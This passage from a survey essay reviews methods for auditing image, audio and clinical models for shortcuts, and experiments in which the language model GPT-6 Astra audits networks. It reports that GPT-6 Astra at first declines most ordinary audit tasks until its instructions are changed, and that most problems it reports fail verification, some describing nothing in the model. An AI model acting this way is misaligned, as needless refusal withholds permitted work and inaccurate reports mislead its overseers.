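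Casper and colleagues' most ambitious argument is that internal access can provide evidence that a flaw is absent. No finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions. Random queries can support a claim such as "fewer than 1 failure in 1,000", but only if future inputs resemble the sampled ones. Suppose an auditor worries that a language model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier can't tell from the model's activations whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative, Casper and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than a set of sample conversations that show no problem. They are right in principle, but the classifier may have failed because it was too simple or the auditor looked at the wrong layer. They accept that these methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem.

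Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. Checking this information may be the easiest way to detect shortcuts. An auditor with a table of pneumonia rates by hospital would have had reason to suspect a shortcut in Zech and colleagues' pooled detector before anyone had run it.

Developers worry that auditors could leak a model. The paper suggests letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or having them work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. It surveys other people's results and reports no experiment of its own. It concludes that internal and outside-the-box access are necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient.

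### When an internal finding counts as evidence

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explaining how a model works can be a way to evaluate it, because a test score doesn't show what the model relies on. They count an explanation as evaluation only if it is falsifiable (some test could prove it wrong), reproducible (it holds up across repeated analyses and on shifted data) and predictive (it correctly forecasts behavior nobody has yet observed).

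Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" needs a gender. Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that one unit in the network causes the masculine form. The unit could stand for "doctor", meaning the model infers gender from profession, or it could stand for "male". The training data can't distinguish the two, so the auditor needs a stress set of sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs. In this example, the internal analysis gives the auditor a specific suspicion to check on shifted data.

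Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their conditions:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Concept probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. A concept bottleneck model must predict concepts chosen by experts and base its answer on them. Attention maps show how strongly a model draws on each part of its input.

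The researchers based the ratings on their own judgment but gave concrete reasons for some of them. In one case, a feature associated with refusing requests, which a sparse autoencoder had found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. This is a concern for an auditor looking for shortcuts, because a feature whose meaning changes on new data is least reliable in the conditions the audit is about.

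Some interpretability researchers doubt that their tools will ever justify high confidence in a model. A network can spread one concept over many units, and current tools explain only part of what it does. Failing to find a flaw by inspecting a model's internals therefore proves little, as does failing to find one by querying it. Models also seem to contain many messy, half-learned rules, which tools detect less well than clearer structures, and a shortcut could well be one of these rules.

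An imperfect internal audit can still be worth using alongside other checks if it catches flaws that they miss. Suppose stress tests miss 30% of flawed models and an internal audit misses 60%. If the misses are unrelated, only 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of flawed models get past both. If the audit catches only models that the stress tests would have caught anyway, 30% still get through. The audit also produces its own false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 10% of sound models, the two together can flag up to 20%.

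## Finding shortcuts inside image classifiers

An auditor who has the weights of an image classifier can look for shortcuts with two main tools, attribution maps and concept probes. Both are quick to run, but each can flag a shortcut that the model doesn't use and miss one that it does.

### Making an attribution map

The auditor chooses a picture and one of the model's outputs, such as the log-odds of melanoma. The software computes the output, then works backward through the network to find its gradient with respect to each pixel. The simplest map plots the size of each gradient as brightness, showing where a slight change to the picture would change the output most.

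Gradients can miss a cue whose effect has leveled off. Suppose the output of the ink unit in the invented mole network from the opening section stops rising once 10% of the picture is violet. At 20% violet, slightly more or less ink changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and the gradient map shows no reliance on ink. Yet removing all the ink would lower the log-odds by 15 × 0.1 = 1.5.

Integrated gradients, the method that DeGrave and colleagues averaged over many reference X-rays, handles this case. For a picture x and a single reference picture r, often an all-black one, it computes

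score of an input = (x − r) × average gradient on the way from r to x.

For the violet share, the gradient is 15 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 7.5. The score is 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5, which equals the ink's effect. Scores depend on the reference, though. With an all-black reference, any black pixel scores zero, however the model uses it.

Other methods vary this procedure. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the picture with random noise added, which reduces speckle. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. Grad-CAM uses one of the last layers, which holds coarse grids that each show where in the picture one learned pattern occurs. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids up, drops negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the picture.

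If the saliency maps for many pictures are bright over the ink, the auditor has reason to suspect that the model relies on it and can test this with counterfactual pairs, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping side markers between X-rays. But a map shows only location, so if a model relies on contrast or blur, which affect a large area at once, the map won't show which property of that area matters.

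### Making a concept probe

The auditor collects pictures labeled for the cue, say 300 with ink and 300 without, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. The auditor then trains a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to tell the two groups apart using the activations from some of the pictures, and measures its accuracy on the rest.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is meant to show whether the model also uses the information the probe detects. The linear classifier defines a direction in the space of activations, pointing from "no ink" toward "ink". For each picture of a class, the auditor takes the dot product of this direction and the gradient of the class score, which gives the rate at which the score would rise if the activations moved toward "ink". The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which that rate is positive. A score near 0.5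 means ink has no consistent effect, and a score near 1 suggests that ink raises the class score.

Either way, the auditor has to name the cue first. An attribution map doesn't require that, so it seems the better tool for finding a shortcut that nobody suspects.

### Planted artifacts and 200 judges

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanation tools can expose shortcuts that users don't already know about. In one earlier demonstration, such a tool had shown that a network identified wolves by the snow behind them. But in several other studies, people had struggled to use these tools to find faults in models.

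The researchers trained classifiers to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognize dog breeds. For the flawed versions, they added an artifact to the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm the flaw, they added the artifact to pictures that the model had put in other classes and counted how often it switched to the artifact's class. They called a model flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every artifact and class. This is a behavioral test that uses counterfactual pairs, so an auditor who already suspects that a model relies on a particular artifact could run it without internal tools.

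They then compared four kinds of attribution map, TCAV, and influence functions, which rank the training pictures by how much each one affected the model's error on a given test picture. For the maps, they used an index of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the ranges across the four kinds of map for the bone-age models:

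| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed model's map of a picture with the artifact, and an ideal map marking only the artifact | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Flawed and sound models' maps of a picture without the artifact | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Flawed and sound models' maps of a picture with the artifact | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row shows that the maps highlighted the tag when the picture contained one, but hardly ever highlighted the blur. The last row concerns false alarms, where the maps highlighted a tag that the model ignored. When a picture had a tag, a sound model's map looked fairly similar to a flawed model's map. The sound models' maps also resembled the ideal map, with similarities of 0.46–0.61 for bone age and 0.73–0.81 for dog breeds.

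TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but was less reliable at detecting the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the maps. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of flawed and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. To find an artifact with influence functions, an auditor has to pick a test picture that contains it and then notice that the top-ranked training pictures contain it too.

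The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the researchers warned some of the participants that there might be artifacts. These are the median answers:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
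| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the flawed models. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for an auditor who doesn't know the artifact. That is right if the aim is a clear rejection, but people without a warning who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated flawed models a point lower than sound ones, and people who saw only predictions did not. The tools may have made their users uneasy without showing them what was wrong.

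### Signals that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. They created ideal explanations and pure-noise explanations, then scored both with the same measures. On the first comparison in the table above, ideal maps scored 1.000 and pure noise 0.965. Because these scores are so close, the measure can't show whether 0.65 is good or bad.

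The researchers' own measure replaces the human judge with a second classifier. For each artifact (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on simple computer-generated shapes. They then used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the second classifier to tell whether a model is flawed from its explanation of one picture. The score is the second classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where 50% is chance.

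| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution map (integrated gradients) | 80% | 83% | 72% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential training pictures | 89% | 88% | 80% | 68% | 87% | 70% |
| Concepts read from activations | 72% | 71% | 74% | 60% | 72% | 57% |

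For the 3D shapes, the maps identified flawed models at least 98% of the time, even when the picture had no artifact and came from a class unrelated to the artifact. People see nothing unusual in those maps. The planted shortcut had evidently changed how the network processed every picture.

This is good evidence that the maps contain more information than people can extract from them, but much weaker evidence that an auditor could use that information. The second classifier had learned from 140 models whose status the researchers knew, and the flawed ones all had the same artifact as the flawed models in the test. An auditor who could assemble such a collection would already know which artifact to look for. Cardozo and colleagues don't claim to have a working detector and present the result as a reason to look for ways to use the hidden information.

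### Why a readable cue may be unused

Suppose an auditor has 500 X-rays from diseased patients and 500 from healthy ones. A metal marker appears in 400 of the diseased images and 100 of the healthy ones. Suppose also that the model's predictions depend only on disease, and that its last layer encodes nothing else.

The auditor trains a probe to recognize the marker from that layer. The probe can't detect the marker, but it can learn to answer "marker" for diseased images and "no marker" for healthy ones. These answers are correct for 400 diseased and 400 healthy images, or 80% of the set. Half of all images have a marker, so guessing without the activations would be right 50% of the time. The probe's higher accuracy comes entirely from the correlation between marker and disease in the audit set, even though it looks like strong evidence of a shortcut.

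TCAV fails here too. Suppose one activation is +1 for diseased images and −1 for healthy ones. Its average is 0.6 among images with a marker and −0.6 among images without one, so the direction from "no marker" to "marker" is the direction from healthy to diseased. Increasing that activation raises the disease score for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, the highest possible.

The auditor can avoid this by choosing or reweighting images so that half of each group has a marker. The probe's accuracy then drops to 50%. But the probe can still mislead if the layer records the marker and later layers ignore it, as the clean skin classifier did with the lens artifact.

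### Dividing a layer's variance among the cues

ICON decomposition, the method that Rane and colleagues tested on skin classifiers with a planted lens artifact, measures all the candidate cues together. The variance of a layer is how much its activations differ from picture to picture. ICON estimates how much of that variance each cue explains, in four steps:

1. The auditor lists every cue with labels and adds the correct answer, such as the diagnosis, to the list.
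2. A standard statistical method, partial least squares, finds the weighted combination of cues and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most strongly. It subtracts what this pair explains and repeats until a new pair adds less than 1%.
3. Within each pair, ICON ranks the cues by weight and adds them one at a time. Each cue gets credit only for variance that the cues before it did not explain.
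4. The credits become shares of the layer's total variance. Whatever remains is the unexplained share.

In the marker example, the correlation between marker and disease is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the marker alone seems to explain 0.6² = 36% of the activation's variance. ICON adds disease first because its link to the activation is stronger. Disease explains all of the variance, so ICON correctly attributes none to the marker.

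The ranking in step 3, which Rane and colleagues chose to reduce false alarms, assigns too little of the variance to a shortcut that is slightly weaker than the real signal. Suppose the activation is 1.1 × disease + 1 × marker, so the model relies on the marker almost as much as on the disease. ICON still adds disease first, assigning it 82% of the variance and the marker 18%. In an audit set where marker and disease were unrelated, the shares would be 55% and 45%. Even with ICON, it is therefore worth choosing an audit set in which the cue and the diagnosis are as unrelated as possible.

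The researchers first tried ICON on 90 networks trained on computer-generated images, for which they could calculate the true importance of each cue. Their error measure runs from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for a completely wrong one. In the two layers before the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the output itself, an ordinary regression method was slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). A probe gave irrelevant cues that had a correlation of 0.6 with a relevant one 8 to 12 times as much importance as uncorrelated cues. With ICON, the ratio was at most 1.2. The comparison somewhat favors ICON, because the true importance is a share of variance, as ICON's score is but a probe's isn't.

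The researchers also audited a skin classifier that had learned the lens artifact, using images where a printed timestamp often appeared together with the lens. The timestamp was correlated with the shortcut rather than with the diagnosis, and the model had never seen one in training. ICON gave the timestamp less than 1% of the importance at every level of correlation. One version of TCAV gave it about 9%, and another gave it between 0.5% and 11%, with large swings between nearly identical audit sets.

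A shortcut can account for a large share of the variance without causing a large loss of accuracy. ICON attributed 43% of the output to the lens for the classifier trained with the lens in 90% of its melanoma images, but that classifier was only 7 percentage points more accurate on images altered in the same way than on clean ones. An approver who wants to know how much harm a shortcut does still needs a stress test.

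### Checking ICON on brain scans

The next two models had no planted flaw, so the researchers needed other evidence. One model sorted MRI scans of middle-aged and older people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, into binge drinkers and people who never binge. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to the person's sex and, after accounting for sex, almost none of it to drinking. A probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked drinking, body mass index and other health traits highly too.

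To check, the researchers trained a new model on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so two-thirds of the original advantage over chance had gone. The remaining 3.3 points could come from a real effect of drinking on the brain or from another shortcut. Sex and drinking had a correlation of 0.23 in the first sample. If men and women were about equally common there, guessing from sex alone would be right about 61% of the time, which is close to the original model's accuracy.

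The other model estimated a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the model's estimates to actual age. The other 30 traits, including income, blood pressure and scanner settings, accounted for very little, and 22% remained unexplained. The probe gave high scores to many of those traits, above all employment status, which is closely tied to age because older people are more often retired.

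Rane and colleagues took the five traits other than age that each method ranked highest, which gave eight traits in all, and ran two checks that use neither method. For the first, they drew two groups of people with the same spread of ages, keeping the natural link between a trait and age in one group and removing it in the other. A model that used income as a stand-in for age, for example, would make larger errors in the second group. They could run this check on six of the eight traits. The average error never changed by more than 0.07 years (about 25 days), and none of the changes was statistically significant.

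The second check was more sensitive. It tested whether the model's estimate and each trait were still correlated after removing from both everything that age and the other seven traits could explain. It found a correlation for the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drinks alcohol, the three traits that ICON had ranked highest after age. Three traits picked at random from the eight would match ICON's top three once in 56 times. Neither check supported the three traits that only the probe had ranked highly, though the first could not be run for employment status.

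The agreement is encouraging, but ICON attributed 0.4% of the variance to the date and about 0.1% to each of the next four traits, so their ranking is fragile. Like probes, ICON finds only cues that the activations encode roughly linearly. The auditor can tell from the unexplained share of the variance that something may be missing from the list, but not what. The method needs a few hundred labeled images and access to activations, but no training data. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with a targeted test on shifted data.

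### Does encoding age or sex make a model unfair?

Networks can often recover a patient's sex or age from a medical image, even where doctors can't. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues (2023) asked whether this information causes unequal performance. They gave a classifier a second output that predicted age, and trained versions where it strengthened or weakened the age information in the shared layers. If the performance gap between age groups grows and shrinks with that information, the model is probably using age as a shortcut. They found cases of this in tests on X-rays and skin images, but also cases where shortcut learning didn't explain the unfairness.

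In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how models behave at new sites, using six collections of chest X-rays along with images of skin and eyes. Training methods that correct for demographic shortcuts reduced the gaps between groups on data from the original source, but the models with the best results on that data were often not the fairest at new sites. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer on new data.

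A later comparison weakens the case for using a probe as the test. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs (effusion) on sets of 10,000 X-rays. Sex and diagnosis agreed in all but 50 images of the most biased set and were unrelated in the balanced set. A probe recovered the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.92 from the biased model and 0.91 from the balanced one, although the balanced model did much better on the group where the biased one was worst. With a different network design, however, the AUC fell from 0.88 for the biased model to 0.76 for the balanced one.

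This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding, which was a tendency across many models tested at new sites. Such a tendency can help a developer choose among candidates, but an approver has to judge one model, and a probe with an AUC of 0.9 would have flagged the fair classifier along with the unfair one. Brown and colleagues learn more by changing the amount of encoded information and observing the effect, but their method requires the training data and many training runs.

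### Comparing three models

OSCAR, the method that Achara and colleagues propose in the same paper, looks for shortcuts by comparing which parts of an image three models rely on. The first is the model under audit. The second is a baseline trained for the same task on data in which a trait such as sex is about equally common among sick and healthy people. The third is trained to predict that trait.

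The auditor makes an attribution map for each model and each test image, divides the maps into regions (for example, blocks of 16 by 16 pixels) and ranks the regions of each map by average score. The median rank of each region over all the images gives one ranking per model. If the audited model ranks regions much as the sex model does, it may be using sex. But two models may agree simply because both look at the lungs, which the baseline does too. OSCAR therefore uses the partial correlation, which is the agreement that remains after removing what the baseline explains:

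(r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)),

where 1 is the audited model, 2 the trait model and 3 the baseline. Suppose the audited model's ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the sex model's and 0.6 with the baseline's, and the sex model and the baseline have a correlation of 0.5. The partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.3)/√(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.72. If the first correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the partial correlation would be zero, because the baseline would explain all of the agreement.

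To test whether the result could be chance, the researchers shuffle the regions 10,000 times and recompute the correlation each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as far from zero as the original. The researchers also resample the test images 10,000 times to get a 95% interval. The p-values are probably too small. Grad-CAM maps start as coarse grids that the software enlarges, so neighboring regions get similar scores. Shuffling destroys that similarity, which makes chance agreement look rarer than it is.

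With the most biased training data, the partial correlations were high in every test:

| Task and trait | Partial correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Blond hair and gender, in photographs of faces | 0.85–0.97 |
| Effusion and sex, in chest X-rays | 0.76–0.92 |
| Alzheimer's disease and sex, in brain scans | 0.89 |

When the researchers added more images that broke the link, the correlation fell toward zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. This shows that the measure responds to the strength of the shortcut. However, this is an easy test for false alarms, because a model trained on nearly balanced data is almost a copy of the baseline. A sound model that differs from the baseline for other reasons, such as coming from a different developer or hospital, would be a harder test.

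OSCAR also shows the auditor which regions contribute most to the agreement, but the auditor needs the training data with the trait recorded and has to train two more models. With those labels, an auditor could measure worst-group accuracy on a balanced test set using query access alone, though this wouldn't locate the evidence as OSCAR does. Achara and colleagues use this measure to confirm that their biased models have a problem.

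### Grouping images by shortcut

OSCAR produces one ranking of image regions for the whole dataset, which can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. Suppose each image has 196 regions, and a hospital label is in the top left corner of half the images and the bottom right corner of the rest. If the top left region ranks first when the label is there and 99th when it isn't, its median rank is 50. The bottom right region gets the same rank, so neither stands out.

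In their 2026 paper on shortcut groups, Achara and colleagues compare the audited model, the trait model and the baseline separately for every image. Each region's shortcut score is the product of two numbers, which measure how far the audited model and the trait model each depart from the ranking that the baseline would predict. If the two models rank a region 1.5 and 1.2 standard deviations away from that prediction, in the same direction, the score is 1.8. A second set of scores measures the agreement between the audited model and the baseline after removing what the trait model explains. The researchers then group images with similar patterns of both scores, using either K-means, which assigns each image to one group, or a factorization method that lets an image belong to several.

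The researchers applied this method to five datasets, including chest X-rays, tissue slides and skin images, and to two network designs. In one dataset, they found several groups of images with different patterns and error rates. A few groups contained a large share of the errors, so an auditor could inspect the images in those groups first.

The highlighted regions need careful interpretation because the product is also 1.8 when both models rank a region equally far in the other direction, so a bright region can be one that both models rank low. The researchers separate the two cases in a further analysis. They also changed images and activations to test whether the mapped regions affect the output. Hiding the regions linked to the real task made the models much worse, and damping the shortcut regions while amplifying the task regions generally narrowed the gaps between subgroups. The second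 result is more useful to an auditor, though the researchers tested both changes together.

### Cues that nobody listed

ICON, OSCAR and the grouping method all need labels for a suspected cue. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tried to identify suspected cues automatically, without access to the classifier's internals. They worked with sound recordings rather than images.

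The method masks different 0.1-second segments of a recording and measures how the classifier's output changes. It keeps the 10% of the recording that matters most and silences the rest. Six audio-language models, which can describe sounds in words, caption what is left. A text model then reduces the captions for each class to a few recurring concepts, and the method keeps those that at least three of the six models support.

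The researchers trained five classifiers on data in which one class always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five did significantly worse without the extra sound, so they had learned the shortcut. For three of those four, the list included the extra sound, which was laughter, male speech or speaking. For the fourth, trained on birds with wind, the list contained only "continuous sound", which an auditor would have to investigate by listening to the clips. The fifth classifier, trained on dogs with ticking clocks, had not learned the shortcut, and its list did not include clocks.

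Some of the concepts were wrong or irrelevant. The list for a clean applause classifier included "beep" and "explosion". The researchers trace the beeps to music that the masking had cut short, and think that the captioning models mistook dense applause for an explosion. Bolaños and colleagues used clips in which the extra sound was present throughout the class, so the method may have more trouble with a cue that appears in only some of a class's clips. A list with a few wrong concepts is still useful if each one is easy to test. Sounds usually are, because the auditor can compare the classifier's accuracy on recordings with and without the suspected sound.

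## Auditing clinical risk models with and without their weights

Many clinical risk models take a few dozen named inputs, such as age and blood pressure, rather than pixels. An auditor with query access can set each input to any value and watch the predicted risk change, so these models are well suited to measuring what internal access adds. In early November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could identify what small networks had learned to do by reading their weights. Critics replied that the model could run code in only some of the experiments. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated these conditions by testing GPT-6 Astra on the same kinds of network with and without a calculator, and with and without the weights.

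### Simulated patients with a planted relationship

Liu and Yang simulated groups of 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained neural networks to predict death within a month. Ten inputs were clinical, such as age and hypertension. Ten more were unnamed laboratory values, so the auditor couldn't use medical knowledge to work out how they were related to death. In some groups, the risk of death rose once one laboratory value passed 6. In others, it rose only when two values were both high, and in the rest the laboratory values had no effect.

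GPT-6 Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced a network's predictions. It had one of three kinds of access:

- the weights in the prompt, and no tools
- a calculator that ran short programs and held the weights
- the same calculator with a function that returned the network's predictions, but without the weights

The researchers fixed the scoring rules before the runs, and a script applied them. To measure the strength of the threshold effect at 6, the script took the rise in log-odds between laboratory values of 5 and 9 and subtracted the rise between 1 and 5. A straight-line effect has a strength of zero because it rises equally over both ranges. The planted term adds 0.9 to the log-odds for each unit above 6, so its strength is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A formula passed if its strength had the same sign as the network's and was at least half as large. On a network with nothing planted,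 a strength of 0.5 or more counted as a false alarm.

These are the shares of runs in which GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship:

| Weights in the network | Weights in the prompt, no tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
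| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With the calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Without tools, it could not finish the arithmetic for the larger networks. It calculated the gradient for one typical patient, aged 60 with every laboratory value at 5, and assumed the same slope held everywhere. The gradient was correct, but a slope measured at 5 is a poor guide to a threshold at 6. Gradient maps of images can fail for the same reason.

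At the two sizes where Liu and Yang tested the calculator both with and without the weights, it succeeded in 12 of 12 runs each way. These scores are weak evidence that it works equally well both ways, because the 95% interval for 12 of 12 extends down to 76%. The fit of the formulas is better evidence, since their strengths were 0.97 to 1.08 times the network's with the weights and 0.97 to 1.10 times without them.

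### Why reordering hidden units changes nothing

An auditor reading a network's weights might recognize a familiar pattern without working out what the network computes. Liu and Yang tested this by rewriting two networks in a way that changed all the weights but kept the predictions the same.

Hidden units are the units between the inputs and the output, like units A and B in the invented mole network from the opening section. Its output is 0.5A + 1.5B − 2. Listing the ink unit first gives 1.5B + 0.5A − 2, which is the same sum, although the weights now appear in a different order. The networks in this study with one hidden layer have the form

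log-odds = c + a₁ tanh(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂ tanh(w₂·x + b₂) + …

where x is the list of inputs and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each hidden unit has its own a, w and b. Swapping two units moves all three together, so only the order of the terms changes. There is a second way to change the weights without changing the function. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's a, w and b gives (−a) × tanh(−z) = a × tanh(z), the same term as before. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey these and other changes that leave a network's function alone.

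The two rewritten networks had eight hidden units each. These can be arranged in 40,320 orders with 256 combinations of signs, so about 10.3 million sets of weights give the same function. GPT-6 Astra, without tools, measured nearly the same strengths before and after the rewriting (2.35 and 2.44 for one network, 1.72 and 1.71 for the other), so it had evidently worked out the function, at least for networks this small.

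Scattering the weights at random is a different test, because it destroys the network's function. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) ran this test on networks that play simple video games in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 tries before the weights were scattered, and performed at chance afterward.

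### Finding deaths that nobody recorded

Liu and Yang also trained a network on records in which they had lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, about 4% of patients, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take dying patients home. The network's log-odds of death for these women were 1.60 lower than those of a network trained on correct records, so a woman with a true risk of 50% would get a predicted risk of about 17%. External validation at a hospital with the same gap in its records would probably miss this error.

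GPT-6 Astra at first declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks. One of its reasons was that nobody can call a group's risk too low without a reference to compare it with. The researchers added a paragraph to its instructions telling it to choose a sensible reference, name it and continue, and it declined none of the next 24 tasks. With the calculator, it invented a balanced population, fitted a model that adds up a separate effect for each input, and looked for groups where the network's predictions differed from that model's. This method requires no patient outcomes.

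The script scored a reported group by dividing the number of patients in both the reported group and the true group by the number in either. The auditor passed if this overlap was at least 0.5 and the stated shift had the right sign and at least half the true size. A report of "women farmers over 70" had an overlap of 0.53.

| Auditor | Found the group | Overlap | False alarms on the network with correct records |
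| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, weights in the prompt, no tools | 2 of 3 | 0.01–0.53 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, calculator with weights | 3 of 3 | 0.99–1.00 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, calculator with predictions only | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 |
| Script: exhaustive search, predictions only | 1 of 1 | 0.53 | 0 of 1 |
| Script: regression tree, predictions only | 0 of 1 | 0.00 | 0 of 1 |

The only false alarm concerned patients with a very low laboratory value, and its reported shift of 0.53 was just above the limit of 0.5. The network does behave oddly for these patients, so the report was accurate, but it was unrelated to the records.

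A departure from the sum of separate effects isn't necessarily an error. In the first experiment, one such departure was real, because the simulated patients' risk did rise only when two laboratory values were both high. Someone who knows how the hospitals record deaths still has to decide whether the departure the audit has found is a real effect or an error.

Repairing the network does require its weights, and GPT-6 Astra did this slightly worse than a script. The task was to raise the women's log-odds by 1.6 without changing anyone else's. With the calculator, GPT-6 Astra raised them by about 1.5 but shifted other patients' log-odds by 0.2 on average. The script also raised the women's log-odds by 1.5, shifted the others' by 0.13, and took 0.2 seconds.

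### Planted flaws in 32 stroke models

Real patient records are messier than simulated ones, and they leave irregularities in a model that an auditor could mistake for faults. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) therefore trained models on data from the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin and heparin on 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. The models used 25 inputs recorded when patients entered the trial.

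The audit covered four kinds of model: logistic regression, neural networks, gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees) and explainable boosting machines (which add up a learned curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs). For each kind, one model predicted death within six months and another predicted death or dependency at six months. These eight clean models had AUCs of about 0.79 on patients who joined the trial later. The researchers made three flawed copies of each, one for each kind of flaw. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times through a calculator that returned only predictions, with a prompt that did not mention planted flaws.

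| Planted flaw | Example | Runs that found it | Copies in which a script found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk too low for a subgroup (log-odds lowered by 1) | Women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step (log-odds changed by 1) | Risk jumps when systolic blood pressure passes 159 | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

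A change of 1 in the log-odds moves a risk of 50% to 27% or 73%. The researchers reversed a risk factor by subtracting twice its effect. For example, if drowsiness added 0.8 to the log-odds in the clean model, it added 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 in the copy.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so this is effectively 23 of 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. It missed a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder (trouble judging where things are) in a logistic regression. This was the smallest effect reversed, at 0.29 on the log-odds scale, and the others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75. The auditor would probably miss more flaws if more of them were that small.

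The experiment can't show whether the weights would have helped. The researchers added each flaw to the model's output inside the calculator, so a flawed copy had the same weights as the clean model. They did only six runs with weights, all on the two clean neural networks, and the auditor's formulas fitted about as well as they did without them (R² of 0.951 with weights and 0.947 without).

### Most of the reported problems failed the check

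GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Its 96 runs listed 1,132, of which a program could check 1,089 by querying the model. A reported subgroup or step passed if its average effect in the model was at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale in the stated direction. A reported reversal passed if the factor lowered the risk on average. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 655 of them did (60%). After seeing this, they sorted the failures:

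- 412 described something that was in the model and at least half as large as stated, but smaller than 0.25.
- 79 described something that held for at least 5% of the training patients but not on average.
- 164 described something that the researchers could not find in the model.

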